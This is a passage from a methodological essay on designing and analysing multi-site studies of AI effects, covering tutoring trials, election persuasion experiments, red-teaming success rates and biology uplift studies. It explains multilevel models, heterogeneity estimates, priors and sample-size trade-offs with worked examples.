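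At Maryland, each instructor either had the AI assistant or did not, so the treatment effect for an individual instructor cannot be estimated. Comparing two instructors who teach the same course does not solve this, since one may teach better or mark more strictly. Differences in marking are especially likely to affect final grades.

Li and colleagues' trial included more institutions than the other three, but its main analysis of learning used only 44 classes, or little more than two per university, counting a class once for each term it took part. Before randomizing, they grouped classes by subject and level, not by university. The classes used 33 types of AI tool in total. Li and colleagues write that the trial lacks the statistical power to distinguish effects across tools or settings.

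### Differences between the tutoring trials

The results differ much more clearly between trials. The estimate from Li and colleagues' analysis by class is 0.55 standard deviations higher than the Maryland estimate for all courses. The standard error of this difference is about 0.2, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

A rough calculation from the four trials, using the Maryland estimate for all courses and the analysis by class from the 19 universities, gives a τ of about 0.23. This happens to match the median that Holzmeister and colleagues found when psychologists used different designs to test the same question. With only four trials, the estimate is very uncertain. It also does not isolate variation between places, because the trials differed in many other ways, including the students' ages and how researchers measured learning.

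Li and colleagues attribute their positive result to letting instructors design the tools, and contrast this with the "top-down" approach of earlier studies, including the one at Maryland. The explanation is plausible, but the trials cannot establish it. Instructors also partly controlled the Maryland assistant, since they chose its course materials and whether it gave direct answers or guided students toward them. The two trials also measured different outcomes, using supervised exams in one and final grades in the other.

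Selection could also have contributed. Li and colleagues recruited a lead researcher at each university, who then recruited instructors, and every instructor had to submit a plan for using AI before randomization. Control classes had equally willing instructors, so this does not bias the comparison within the trial, but the gain may be smaller for instructors who would not have volunteered. The main analysis also dropped two treated classes that did not properly introduce their tools. A university that adopts AI everywhere will have some classes like these, but an analysis that kept the two classes gave similar results.

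### How much people use the tool

A trial usually randomizes access to a tool, and people then decide how much to use it. If access does nothing for people who never use the tool, then

effect at a site = share who use it × average effect on users.

Suppose an AI tutor raises users' scores by 0.30 standard deviations at every school. Average scores would rise by 0.21 standard deviations at a school where 70% of students use it, and by 0.045 at a school where 15% do. The effect of access differs between the schools even though the tutor works equally well in both.

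Use varied widely in these trials. In Sierra Leone, where teachers built Gemini into their lessons, 69% of students engaged with it. In Tennessee, nearly all students with access to Khanmigo tried it at least once, but Oreopoulos and Low describe engagement as "thin", according to LA School Report. They estimate that a full year of active participation in the sessions would raise scores by 0.14 standard deviations, about twice the effect of being assigned to them.

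Use can also differ between sites with the same programme. LA School Report describes another AI tutoring study in which students averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, although the programme expected two 30-minute sessions a week. Use in both districts was so far below that target that neither result would be much evidence of how well the tutor works when used as intended.

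Students at Maryland used the AI tutor too little for their use to explain the fall in grades. In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, Bartanen (2026) points out that only about 15% of students with access ever used the tutor, and about 40% of those users had only one session. If the whole fall of 0.37 standard deviations came from the users, each would have lost an average of about 2.5 standard deviations, which is not believable after so few sessions. Bartanen argues that so little use should have almost no effect.

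That objection seems right about the tutor itself. The grades could have fallen because instructors with the assistant changed how they taught, or because the 15 instructors who received it happened to mark more strictly than the other 15. In either case, the result is poor evidence about how AI tutoring affects the students who use it. It also shows a limit of the formula above, because differences in use can change the size of an effect but cannot turn a benefit into a harm.

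Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, describes a study of 6,000 middle-school students in Arizona who had access to an AI maths tutor called Goblins. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar students who used it less or not at all, but Barshay notes that the users may have been more motivated. Good results among heavy users at a site therefore do not necessarily mean that the site has found a better way to use AI.

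Researchers can get better evidence by randomizing the support that leads people to use a tool. Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, in *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, did this in 83 Indian schools that all had Khan Academy. The large gains from supervised support suggest that two sites with the same software can get very different results if only one helps people use it, although the tool in this study was not an AI tutor.

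How much participants use the AI probably matters more in uplift studies than in persuasion experiments. People assigned to talk to an AI in a persuasion experiment normally have to do so, whereas participants in an eight-week laboratory trial can ignore it. A site whose staff showed participants how to photograph their experiments and ask a model for advice might therefore find a larger effect than one whose staff did not. This is a guess, because heavier users in the trial by Hong and colleagues did not clearly do better.

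## Statistical models for combining results from several sites

An analyst can analyze results from several sites in three ways. Complete pooling assumes that the treatment effect is the same at every site and uses all the data to produce one estimate. Separate estimates use only each site's own data. Partial pooling estimates how much the true effects vary between sites, then moves each site's estimate toward the overall mean, more strongly when that site's data are imprecise.

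Complete pooling hides any real variation between sites, and the largest or most precise site dominates the combined estimate. Separate estimates exaggerate the variation. With 100 people per site, for example, each standardized effect has a margin of error of about 0.4, so a ranking of ten sites would mostly reflect chance. Partial pooling reduces both problems, but it assumes that the sites are comparable in the sense described earlier, so it would be a mistake to pull a result from virologists toward the mean of several groups of students.

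### The multilevel model

A multilevel model for a trial with several sites gives every site its own baseline and its own effect:

yᵢⱼ = αⱼ + θⱼTᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ, where the θⱼ have mean μ and standard deviation τ.

Here yᵢⱼ is the outcome of person i at site j, and Tᵢⱼ is 1 if that person had AI and 0 if not. The baseline αⱼ is the control group's outcome level at the site, θⱼ is the site's treatment effect, and εᵢⱼ is the variation between individuals, with standard deviation σ. The baselines also have a mean and standard deviation, and can be correlated with the effects. For example, AI may help less at sites where most of the control group succeeds without it. If the outcome is success or failure, the same equation describes the log-odds of success.

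Analysts sometimes include the varying baseline but give all the sites a single effect. The baseline takes care of strict graders and weak participants, so the model looks as if it allows for differences between sites. But it ignores differences in the effect, and its interval for the average effect is too narrow. With J sites of n people each, half of them treated, the squared standard error of the average effect is

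τ²/J + 4σ²/(Jn).

A model with a single effect leaves out the first term. Suppose ten sites each test 200 people, σ is 1 and τ is 0.15. The correct standard error is 0.065, but the single-effect model gives 0.045, and its 95% interval contains the true average only about 82% of the time. Recruiting more people at the same sites makes the interval less reliable. With 2,000 people per site, the model's standard error falls to 0.014 while the correct one falls only to 0.050, and the interval contains the true average only about 42% of the time.

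The model also produces the partially pooled estimate for each site:

θ̂ⱼ = (1 − Bⱼ)yⱼ + BⱼM, with Bⱼ = σⱼ²/(σⱼ² + τ²).

In this formula yⱼ is the site's own estimate, σⱼ its standard error and M the estimated overall mean. The shrinkage factor Bⱼ is the fraction of the distance from yⱼ to M that the site's estimate moves. It is 1 when τ is zero, which gives complete pooling, and approaches 0 as τ grows, which gives separate estimates.

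Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have promoted these models for tests of AI systems. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) describe software that fits them to test results in which repeated attempts are grouped by question and questions by subject area. They argue that statistical models that ignore this structure give overconfident conclusions, and that partial pooling keeps estimates stable with fewer than 20 data points. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares the approach with three others, including the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of related results. On a test of AI agents, the multilevel estimates of how much reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the bootstrap estimates. Both papers concern tests without human participants, but the same statistical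 structure applies to multi-site studies, with sites in place of subject areas and participants in place of questions.

### A worked example from three elections

The election experiments by Lin and colleagues in the US, Canada and Poland provide real numbers for these formulas. The three experiments differed in design as well as country, so the τ below reflects both differences. Lin and colleagues describe the US analysis of vote choice as exploratory and post hoc.

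The three centre-left candidates' estimates are below, in percentage points. Each standard error is the width of the 95% interval divided by 3.92.

| Experiment | Candidate | Effect (95% interval) | Standard error | Weight in complete pooling | Weight with random effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | Harris | 3.06 (1.75 to 4.37) | 0.67 | 82% | 39% |
| Canada | Carney | 8.43 (5.06 to 11.79) | 1.72 | 12% | 33% |
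| Poland | Trzaskowski | 9.48 (4.54 to 14.41) | 2.52 | 6% | 28% |

Complete pooling weights each estimate by 1/σⱼ² and gives a mean of 4.1 points, with an interval from 2.9 to 5.3. The Canadian and Polish estimates both lie well outside that interval. The US estimate gets most of the weight because it is much more precise than the others.

Cochran's Q is 13.35, against an expected 2 if all three experiments had the same true effect (P = 0.001). The formula for τ² given earlier, known as the DerSimonian–Laird method, then gives

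τ² = (13.35 − 2) / 0.853 = 13.3,

so τ is about 3.6 points and I² is 85%. Adding τ² to every sampling variance before calculating the weights makes the weights much more equal and raises the mean to 6.6. The uncertainty around that mean depends heavily on the method:

| Interval | Range (points) |
|---|---|
| Usual 95% interval for the mean | 2.1 to 11.2 |
| Hartung–Knapp 95% interval for the mean | −2.2 to 15.4 |
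| 95% prediction interval, 2 degrees of freedom | −12.0 to 25.2 |

The usual interval treats the estimate of τ as exact and multiplies the standard error by 1.96. The Hartung–Knapp method recalculates the standard error from the scatter of the estimates around the mean, and uses the t-distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. With three experiments the multiplier is 4.30, which accounts for all of the extra width, since the recalculated standard error is smaller here (2.04 instead of 2.32). Some analysts keep the larger of the two standard errors, which would give an interval of −3.4 to 16.6.

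The interval of −2.2 to 15.4 is for the average effect over a wider population of similar experiments, and it is wide because three results provide little information about that population. It would be odd to conclude from it that the AI may have had no effect in these three experiments, since all three found a clearly positive one.

The prediction interval is wider still. With k − 2 degrees of freedom, the other convention mentioned earlier, it would run from −48 to 62 points, which is too wide to be useful. Even the narrower version applies only to a new experiment comparable with these three, and they differ in so many ways that it is hard to say what would count as comparable.

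Partial pooling changes the individual estimates very little at the estimated τ, and much more if τ is really smaller:

| | Separate | Partial pooling, τ = 3.6 | Partial pooling, τ = 1 | Complete pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | 3.1 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| Canada | 8.4 | 8.1 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Poland | 9.5 | 8.6 | 5.7 | 4.1 |

The Polish estimate moves furthest because it is the least precise. At τ = 1 it even drops below the Canadian one.

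Pooling the rival candidates' estimates (2.22 for Trump, 9.81 for Poilievre and 6.25 for Nawrocki) gives similar results. The mean is 6.0 points, τ is 4.3, and the Hartung–Knapp interval runs from −3.7 to 15.6. Each country's two estimates come from the same participants, so pooling all six as if they were independent would add degrees of freedom but overstate the evidence.

### Estimating τ from few sites

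The estimate of 3.6 for τ is uncertain and depends heavily on the US experiment. Two other common methods give 2.9 and 3.3. A standard 95% interval for τ, which contains every value that would make the observed scatter unsurprising, runs from about 1.2 to 22 points. Leaving out the US experiment reduces the estimate to zero, while leaving out Poland gives 3.6 and leaving out Canada gives 4.1.

McShane and colleagues warn that with few sites, standard methods tend to underestimate τ and return zero "implausibly often". For example, if there are three equally large sites and the true τ equals each site's standard error, the DerSimonian–Laird estimate will be zero about 39% of the time. An analyst who accepts the zero will report a narrow interval and no variation between sites.

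A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value of τ is before seeing the data, and updates it with the results. The interval for the mean then averages over the plausible values of τ instead of relying on a single one. The choice of prior matters a lot with three sites but hardly at all with many.

*Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models* (Gelman, 2006) recommends starting with a uniform prior, which treats all values of τ as equally plausible, unless there are fewer than about five groups. Gelman illustrates the problem with results from courses that prepared students for a university admissions test. The uniform prior worked well with eight schools, but with only three it left substantial probability on unrealistically large values of τ, so the schools' estimates would have moved too little toward the mean. Similarly,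 a uniform prior for the three elections leaves nearly an 8% probability that τ is above 50 percentage points, which is implausibly large for the effect of a short chat on voting.

For the three schools, Gelman used a half-Cauchy prior, which is highest at zero and falls slowly. Polson and Scott (2012), in *On the Half-Cauchy Prior for a Global Scale Parameter*, argue for making it the default in place of the inverse-gamma prior. Gelman also rejects the inverse-gamma as a supposedly neutral choice, because the results depend on arbitrary settings of the prior when τ may be close to zero. More recent advice favours priors that fall faster. A post on Gelman's blog, *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation* (2018), reports a move to the half-normal, the right-hand half of a bell curve centred on zero. Röver, Bender and colleagues (2020), in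 *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter*, also focus on the half-normal. In their comparison of priors with a median of 1, the half-normal puts 95% of its probability below 2.9, and the half-Cauchy puts 95% below 12.7.

The scale of the prior usually matters more than its shape. Applying three half-normal priors to the election estimates gives approximately these results:

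| Scale of the prior | 95% of prior probability is below | Median of τ after seeing the data | 95% interval for the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 3.9 | 2.4 | 2.7 to 10.2 |
| 5 points | 9.8 | 3.8 | 0.9 to 12.7 |
| 10 points | 19.6 | 4.7 | −1.5 to 15.4 |

The conclusion depends on the prior, since the interval excludes zero with the first two priors and includes it with the third. An analyst who reports only one of the rows can fairly be accused of choosing the answer. But the methods without priors also require a choice. The usual interval treats an unreliable estimate of τ as exact, while the Hartung–Knapp interval avoids this but loses most of its precision. Röver and colleagues note that frequentist intervals have trouble reaching their stated coverage when there are few studies. They also accept that no single prior is correct, and that analysts with different starting assumptions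 may reach different conclusions from the same data. The sensible response is a sensitivity analysis like the table above, with the main prior fixed before the results are known.

Evidence from other studies can help set the scale of the prior for τ. Röver and colleagues cite 189 estimates of τ from psychological meta-analyses, with a median of 0.20 standard deviations and a 95th percentile of 0.66. Those meta-analyses combined studies with different designs, whereas the multi-laboratory replications described earlier used shared protocols and had a median τ of only 0.06. For sites in AI studies that share a protocol, a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.2 seems reasonable, since it puts 95% of its probability below 0.39. For separate studies, a scale of 0.5 makes values up to about 1 plausible.

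Statisticians also disagree about whether it is worse to overestimate or underestimate τ. *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021) describes a conservative prior that favours small values of τ, for cases where wrongly inferring large variation would be a serious mistake. Röver and colleagues suggest that overestimating τ often does less harm, because it leads to wider intervals and less pooling. The second argument is stronger for a developer that wants to show a model is safe everywhere. But if a regulator acts only on clear evidence that AI helps people do something dangerous, the wider intervals from an overestimated τ could delay action.

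*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which introduces a statistical tool for small AI evaluations, uses frequentist methods but acknowledges that one of its own recommendations is evidence for Bayesian ones. It treats reporting no uncertainty estimate as a much greater danger than the choice between the two approaches. That seems right for most AI studies, although with three sites the choice of method can change the conclusion.

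### When only these sites matter

Sometimes nobody needs to generalize. If a company has three offices and wants to know how much an AI tool helped in those offices, the population of possible offices is irrelevant. The analyst can then use fixed site effects, which means giving each site its own effect without assuming that the effects come from a common distribution. (The similar term "fixed-effect meta-analysis" often refers to complete pooling, which assumes a single effect.)

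For the three elections, the simple average of the effects is 7.0 points, with a 95% interval of 5.0 to 9.0. This interval is much narrower than the Hartung–Knapp interval of −2.2 to 15.4 because it accounts only for sampling error. Both are correct, but the narrow interval is for the average effect in these three experiments, and the wide one is for the average over all the experiments they might represent.

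There is a good case for fixed effects when sites are few and nobody chose them at random. The three elections are not a sample from any clear population, so a normal distribution of election effects is only a convenient assumption, and τ is its least certain part. Fixed effects don't require that assumption. However, most safety decisions concern people outside the study. A developer that tests AI assistance at three universities wants to know what would happen elsewhere, and the fixed-effects interval leaves out the variation between sites needed to predict that. Fixed effects also give up partial pooling, so the estimates for small sites stay noisy.

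Gelman similarly distinguishes the standard deviation of the effects at the sites in the study from τ, which describes the spread across the whole population of sites. When sites are few, the data determine the first more precisely than τ. A study with three or four sites could report the first as a description of what it found and make a weaker claim about τ.

### Attempts within people and teams

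Red-teaming data have more levels than data from a simple trial, because each attempt belongs to a person and each person belongs to a team. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variation in outcomes that lies between teams, and it measures how much attempts by the same team resemble one another.

Suppose nine teams each make 180 attempts, 1,620 in all, and ρ is 0.05. The design effect is the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of the overall success rate:

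1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 179 × 0.05 = 9.95,

where m is the number of attempts per team. Dividing 1,620 by 9.95 gives about 163. For estimating how often a typical team's attacks succeed, the 1,620 attempts are worth only as much as 163 independent ones.

Even a correlation of 0.05 matters. If the average success rate is 20%, it means that the teams' true rates have a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. The standard error of the overall rate is then 3.1 points, while an analyst who ignored the differences between teams would report 1.0.

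More attempts by the same teams add little precision. Nine teams' attempts are never worth more than 9/0.05 = 180 independent attempts, however many they make. Splitting the same 1,620 attempts among 18 teams raises their value from 163 to about 297 independent attempts. Organisers who want a precise success rate should therefore spend their money on more teams.

People within teams add another layer. Suppose each team has six members who make 30 attempts each, and the correlation is 0.15 between attempts by the same person and 0.05 between attempts by different members of a team. The design effect becomes

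1 + 29 × 0.15 + 150 × 0.05 = 12.85,

and the 1,620 attempts are worth about 126.

These figures apply to the level of an outcome. A comparison of two models can be much more precise if every team attacks both, because a skilled team raises both rates. If each team makes 90 attempts on each model, both rates are near 20%, and skill adds the same number of points to both, the standard error of the difference is about 1.9 points. If the true difference varies between teams with a standard deviation of 8 points, the standard error rises to about 3.3. This variation has the same role as τ in a trial, and a statistical model that lets the level vary between teams but assumes the same difference for all of them will again understate the uncertainty.

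### Target models and graders

Target models and graders do not fit inside teams. If every team attacks every model, and every grader scores answers from every team, then teams, models and graders are crossed. A multilevel model can give each of them its own term:

log-odds of success = overall level + team + person + target model + grader + (team × target model).

Every term after the overall level has its own standard deviation. The last term, an interaction, allows for some teams being especially good at attacking particular models. If its standard deviation is large, teams may disagree about which model is safer.

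Researchers already use models of this kind in related work. In *LearnLM* (2024), a study of AI tutors, people role-played learners with each system several times, and experts assessed each system several times. The analysis therefore used hierarchical regressions to avoid overstating certainty. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) models safety ratings with separate terms for the rater and the conversation. Such models can also be frequentist. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of AI systems that mark short answers, begins with frequentist models with separate terms for questions, studies and AI models. Its most cautious versions also let the effect of a question vary between studies.

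The statistical model needs a separate term for graders because they can change the result as much as the attackers do. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), an early large exercise with human attackers, raters showed low agreement on whether attacks had succeeded. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compares eight automated ways of judging harm on the same outputs. The choice of judge and threshold changed the success rates and, in one comparison, changed which of two models looked more robust. The statistical model also needs an interaction between grader and target model to allow for such a reversal.

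*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) explains how to include graders in the main analysis instead of checking them separately. An interaction between grader and target model can show whether an AI grader favours outputs from its own model family. An interaction between grader and item shows whether graders disagree more about some answers than others. The analysis can also group individual graders by type, human or automated, so that one unusually strict person does not make humans in general look strict. The worked examples use simulated data, so they do not show how large these effects are in real studies.

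Separating the effects of teams from those of graders still requires the cross-grading described earlier, however many terms the statistical model contains. Two target models are too few to usefully estimate how much models vary in general, so it makes more sense to treat them as fixed effects and report the difference between them.

Feffer and colleagues, whose review of red-teaming instructions appeared earlier, also ran an experiment that shows both the value of crossed models and their limits. It had no human participants. They rewrote five real sets of instructions to cover three risk domains at three levels of detail, and gave the resulting 45 versions to an AI attacker. The attacker made 22,500 attacks on five target models, and an AI grader scored the responses. A crossed model then gave these standard deviations on the log-odds scale:

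| Source | Levels | Standard deviation | Typical change in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 5 | 0.27 | × 1.31 |
| Risk domain | 3 | 0.21 | × 1.24 |
| Original instructions | 5 | 0.14 | × 1.16 |

The data can't really support Feffer and colleagues' conclusion that the choice of risk domain matters nearly as much as the choice of target model. The number of attacks is huge, but the standard deviation for domains is estimated from three domains and the one for models from five. Even if the success rate for every domain and model were known exactly, a 95% interval for the standard deviation would run from about 0.11 to 1.3 for domains and from 0.16 to 0.78 for models. As Feffer and colleagues point out, the third row also understates the influence of the original instructions, because other terms in the statistical model had already absorbed part of it.

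Feffer and colleagues also model the level of detail in the description of a harm as having the same effect in every domain. Attacks succeeded slightly less often with the most detailed description than with the least detailed (17.3% against 18.3%, reported P = 0.03). But the difference was −3.9 percentage points for harm to autonomy, −2.1 for physical harm and +2.0 for psychological harm. If the three domains are treated as a sample of risks in general, the average difference is −1.3 points, with a 95% interval from about −8.8 to 6.2. Feffer and colleagues do describe this variation between domains, and their P value is easier to defend if only those three domains matter.

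### Explaining differences between sites

Analysts who find variation between sites usually look next for a moderator, a characteristic that makes the effect larger or smaller. Many obvious candidates, such as the country, the date or the strictness of the staff, have only one value per site. The number of sites therefore limits the evidence for these moderators, and any other difference between the sites could also explain the variation.

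The three elections illustrate the danger, because any feature that sets the American experiment apart from the other two would explain the results equally well. One such feature is the date, since the American election took place in 2024 and the other two in 2025. An analyst who proposed that AI became more persuasive in 2025 would find that the 2025 effects are on average 5.7 points larger, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 8.8, and that adding the date to the model reduces the estimate of τ to zero. This result is highly significant and explains all the measured variation, but the analyst would get exactly the same numbers by using whether Donald Trump was on the ballot instead of the date.

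Adding sites helps separate the effects of site features only if those features vary independently. If all the sites that supply the newest model also recruit the most skilled participants, a study with thirty sites will confound model and skill as much as a study with three.

Data on individual participants can break some of this confounding. Suppose site A's participants have used AI for an average of one year and site B's for three years, and AI adds 5 points at site A and 11 at site B. The site averages suggest that each extra year of experience adds 3 points to the effect. With individual records, the analyst can check whether people with more experience also gain more than others at the same site. One way is to add two terms to the multilevel model:

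effect for person i at site j = θⱼ + b(xᵢⱼ − x̄ⱼ) + c·x̄ⱼ.

xᵢⱼ is the person's experience, and x̄ⱼ is the site's average. The coefficient b comes from comparisons within sites, and c from comparisons between them. In this version, θⱼ is the part of the site's effect that experience does not explain. If b is 0.5 points per year, experience accounts for about 1 point of the 6-point difference between the sites, and something else probably explains the rest. If b is close to 3, experience is a much better explanation for the difference.

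Comparing more and less experienced users within a site holds the staff, tasks, graders and model version constant, which comparing site averages does not. The within-site comparison is still observational, and experienced users may differ in other ways, such as education. It also cannot estimate the effects of features that everyone at a site shares. For example, individual data from a site with strict staff cannot show what lenient staff would have done there.

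McShane and colleagues describe a similar case in psychology. In one of the anchoring experiments mentioned earlier, people see a high or low number and then estimate the distance from San Francisco to New York. If the number influenced Europeans more than Americans, the cause could be culture or Americans' better knowledge of the distance. Researchers could measure each person's knowledge and add it to the model, or ask about the distance from Rome to Berlin and see whether the pattern reverses.

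One recommended approach is to fit a single multilevel model to the individual records from all laboratories and all effects in a project. Researchers usually estimate τ, the between-laboratory standard deviation, separately for each effect from one summary number per laboratory. If a project measures many effects, a joint model can partially pool the τ values as well as the effects, so that data on the other effects help to estimate a τ that would otherwise be estimated poorly. An uplift study with five tasks at six sites could use the same kind of model, although the tasks would need to be similar enough for their τ values to be related.

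The analyst can also use individual records to apply the same exclusions and outcome scale at every site. Individual records also help when outcomes are rare, because a multilevel logistic model can include data from sites where nobody completes the task. The model can't make up for missing information, though. A better model of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues would still have been based on only nine completions.

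## Planning and reporting a study with several sites

A study's design should follow from the decision it will inform. Suppose a developer plans to add safeguards to a model if AI access raises novices' success on a biology task by at least 30 percentage points. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, includes a similar threshold in an invented example. With several sites, this rule is ambiguous. If the effect averages 20 points and its standard deviation across sites (τ) is 8, the average is below the threshold, but about one site in ten has a true effect above 30. The developer should decide before the study whether the threshold applies to the average, to a new site or to the worst case.

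### Starting from the decision

The average effect matters most when harm adds up across many people, as it might if AI persuaded voters. In that case, the study needs many sites that together resemble the population of interest, but each site can be small. If the decision concerns only the sites in the study, the analyst can use fixed site effects, and a few large sites are enough.

To predict the effect at a new site, researchers need good estimates of both the average effect and τ. Very small sites are less useful for estimating τ, because sampling error hides the real differences between them.

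When one capable group could do great harm, researchers should look for the conditions in which the effect is likely to be largest, for example by recruiting people who use AI well and giving them models without safeguards. Most of the experts whom McCaslin and colleagues interviewed thought that participants in tests of a model's maximum capability should get AI training or already know the tools. But the highest estimate from a set of sites tends to be too high. If twelve sites of 100 people all had a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations, the highest of the twelve estimates would average about 0.53. Before acting on such a result, the organisers should repeat the study at that site with new participants.

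The decision also determines the control condition. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that compared a pre-release version of the model Beam with an existing model, Kimi K3. That control makes sense if the question is how much risk the release would add to what people can already do. Hong and colleagues, whose control group had only the internet, asked how much AI helps at all, so readers cannot convert one study's result into the other's.

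In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) fix the criteria before the study begins, including who counts as a non-expert and what counts as material uplift. They estimate separately how much a model helps people write a plan from scratch and how much it helps them improve an existing plan. For the first estimate, they compare people who planned with the model and people who planned without it. For the second, some of the people who had planned without the model revised their plans with it the next day. Because nobody revised a plan without the model, some of the improvement could come from the extra day of work.

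After a pilot with volunteers, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concludes that formal hypothesis testing does not make sense for uplift studies, because regulators are not currently making a single "go/no-go" decision. It recommends describing how AI changes people's behaviour instead. That is good advice for a pilot, but some developers do tie decisions to thresholds, and description alone cannot show whether two sites differ by more than chance.

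### More sites or more participants

In standard deviation units, the variance given earlier for the average effect over J sites of n people is

τ²/J + 4/(Jn).

Adding participants reduces only the second term, while adding sites reduces both. The table shows the margins for 1,200 people divided among different numbers of sites when τ is 0.2. These margins use the t-distribution with J − 1 degrees of freedom and assume that the study estimates τ correctly.

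| Sites | People per site | Standard error of the average | 95% margin for the average | 95% margin for a new site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 400 | 0.129 | ±0.56 | ±1.02 |
| 6 | 200 | 0.100 | ±0.26 | ±0.57 |
| 12 | 100 | 0.082 | ±0.18 | ±0.48 |
| 24 | 50 | 0.071 | ±0.15 | ±0.44 |

A study of 1,200 people at a single site would have a standard error of 0.058, smaller than any in the table, but only for the effect at that site. As an estimate of the average effect across sites, the same result has a standard error of 0.208. Researchers could not calculate this larger figure from the study's data, because one site provides no information about τ.

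The margin for a new site shrinks slowly after 12 sites and cannot fall below about 0.39, because the sites themselves differ. With 1,200 people in total, the usual test for heterogeneity would detect a τ of 0.2 only about half the time, whether the organisers used 3 sites or 24. Adding sites gives the test more results to compare but leaves fewer people at each site, which makes each result noisier. Twelve sites with 400 people each would detect it about 97% of the time.

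Explaining the differences takes still more data. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) estimates that testing an interaction, such as AI helping more at universities than at companies, requires about four times the sample needed for the average effect. That figure applies if the gap between the two kinds of site is as large as the average effect. A gap half that size would require sixteen times the sample instead of four.

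The best number of people per site also depends on costs. For a fixed budget, the variance is lowest when

n = (2/τ) × √(cost of adding a site / cost of adding a participant).

The post for METR describes most of the costs of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial as fixed. A second site could reuse the task designs but would need its own laboratory and staff. Suppose a new site costs $500,000 and each participant $2,500. With a τ of 0.2, the best size is about 140 people per site. A budget of $5 million would pay for six sites with 800 people in total and give a standard error of 0.108. Two sites with 1,600 people in total would cost the same and give a standard error of 0.150. If τ were only 0.06, the median in psychology experiments with a shared protocol, the best size would be about 470 people per site, and the same budget would pay for three sites.

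Laboratory studies also face limits that more funding does not easily remove. Hong and colleagues needed a fully equipped laboratory at biosafety level 2. McCaslin and colleagues note that some organisations can use only their own employees or people with security clearance. These participants may know more than the people the study is meant to represent, and colleagues may help one another.

Many laboratory studies will therefore have only two or three sites. With so few, researchers can detect a large difference in the effect between sites but cannot estimate τ well. The organisers could add cheaper written tasks at a dozen other sites, though τ for written tasks would be only a rough guide to τ for laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from written tests, computer analyses and laboratory studies.

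A study can also add sites over time. The METR post proposes a new trial about every six months. If each trial used a different laboratory, the site and the AI model would change together. Keeping one laboratory in every trial, with new participants each time, would help show how much of the change in results came from newer models.

### What to hold fixed

Sites should standardise everything that could accidentally affect results. They should also record their settings and share their code and logs. Doing this allowed members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to explain why their maths scores conflicted. In a study with participants, four parts of the protocol deserve the most attention.

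The model version is the hardest to control. Experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues proposed that providers guarantee fixed versions for the length of a study, label each version and configuration, and give researchers access to older versions through secure systems. These measures all depend on the providers. A fixed version also becomes outdated quickly. Four new frontier models came out while the laboratory trial was running. One solution is to keep the original model for the main comparison and add a third group that uses a newer one. If a provider changes the model anyway, all sites should switch on the same day.

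For the control condition, Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested standard sets of tools for common settings, such as academic research, and a clear statement of which older technology the AI replaces. "Internet access" is too vague a description of the control condition because, as McCaslin and colleagues point out, search engines now include AI and websites contain AI-generated text. Search features can also differ between countries, so the protocol should list which tools participants may use and which the staff must block.

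All participants should receive AI training before randomization, as they did in the laboratory trial. If only the AI group were trained, its members might also learn some biology from the examples, and the study would overstate the effect of the AI.

For grading, the organisers can use the cross-grading described earlier, after removing any sign of the site or group from the answers.

### What to vary on purpose

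A perfectly standardized study may show only what happens under one protocol. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that, for misuse, finding no uplift on one pathway to harm does not rule out uplift on others. The psychology projects add to this concern because effects varied far more between designs than between populations.

Suppose six sites test 1,200 people, and the effect has a standard deviation of 0.1 between sites and 0.2 between sets of tasks. If these two sources of variation simply add up, the variance of the average over both is

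0.1²/J + 0.2²/D + 4/1,200,

where D is the number of task sets. With one task set, the standard error is 0.212. Dividing the same people among 24 sites hardly helps, because the standard error is still 0.209. Using four task sets at the original six sites reduces it to 0.122. An analyst who used one task set and ignored the variation between tasks would report 0.071, which is far too small for a conclusion about biology tasks in general.

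Every site should use every task set and assign participants to task sets at random, so that the analyst can separate the effect of the site from the effect of the tasks. This design makes the study more complicated and leaves fewer people per task at each site.

Shared task libraries would make this easier. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested that groups of organisations build them together, consult experts on which tasks are realistic, and score the steps within each task as well as the final result. A library needs several tasks for each skill so that researchers can choose among them at random. If every team used the same task, their results might agree only because they all tested the same narrow thing.

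Skill is another good candidate for planned variation. Gupta and colleagues set a minimum and a maximum level of knowledge for participants. In biology, for example, participants needed at least one relevant college course but could not have completed a degree in the field. Using the same limits at every site reduces accidental differences, but a course may cover much more in one country than in another. Results from a short skills test would be more comparable. The organisers can then recruit participants at two or more skill levels at every site and report the effect for each level, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends for user groups in general.

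It makes sense to hold fixed whatever the decision specifies, such as the model a developer wants to release, and to vary what will differ in real use. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* endorses broader claims when researchers have planned or replicated such variation, for example in user expertise, related models and study sites. Accidental variation is much less useful because it tends to affect several things at once.

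### Running the sites

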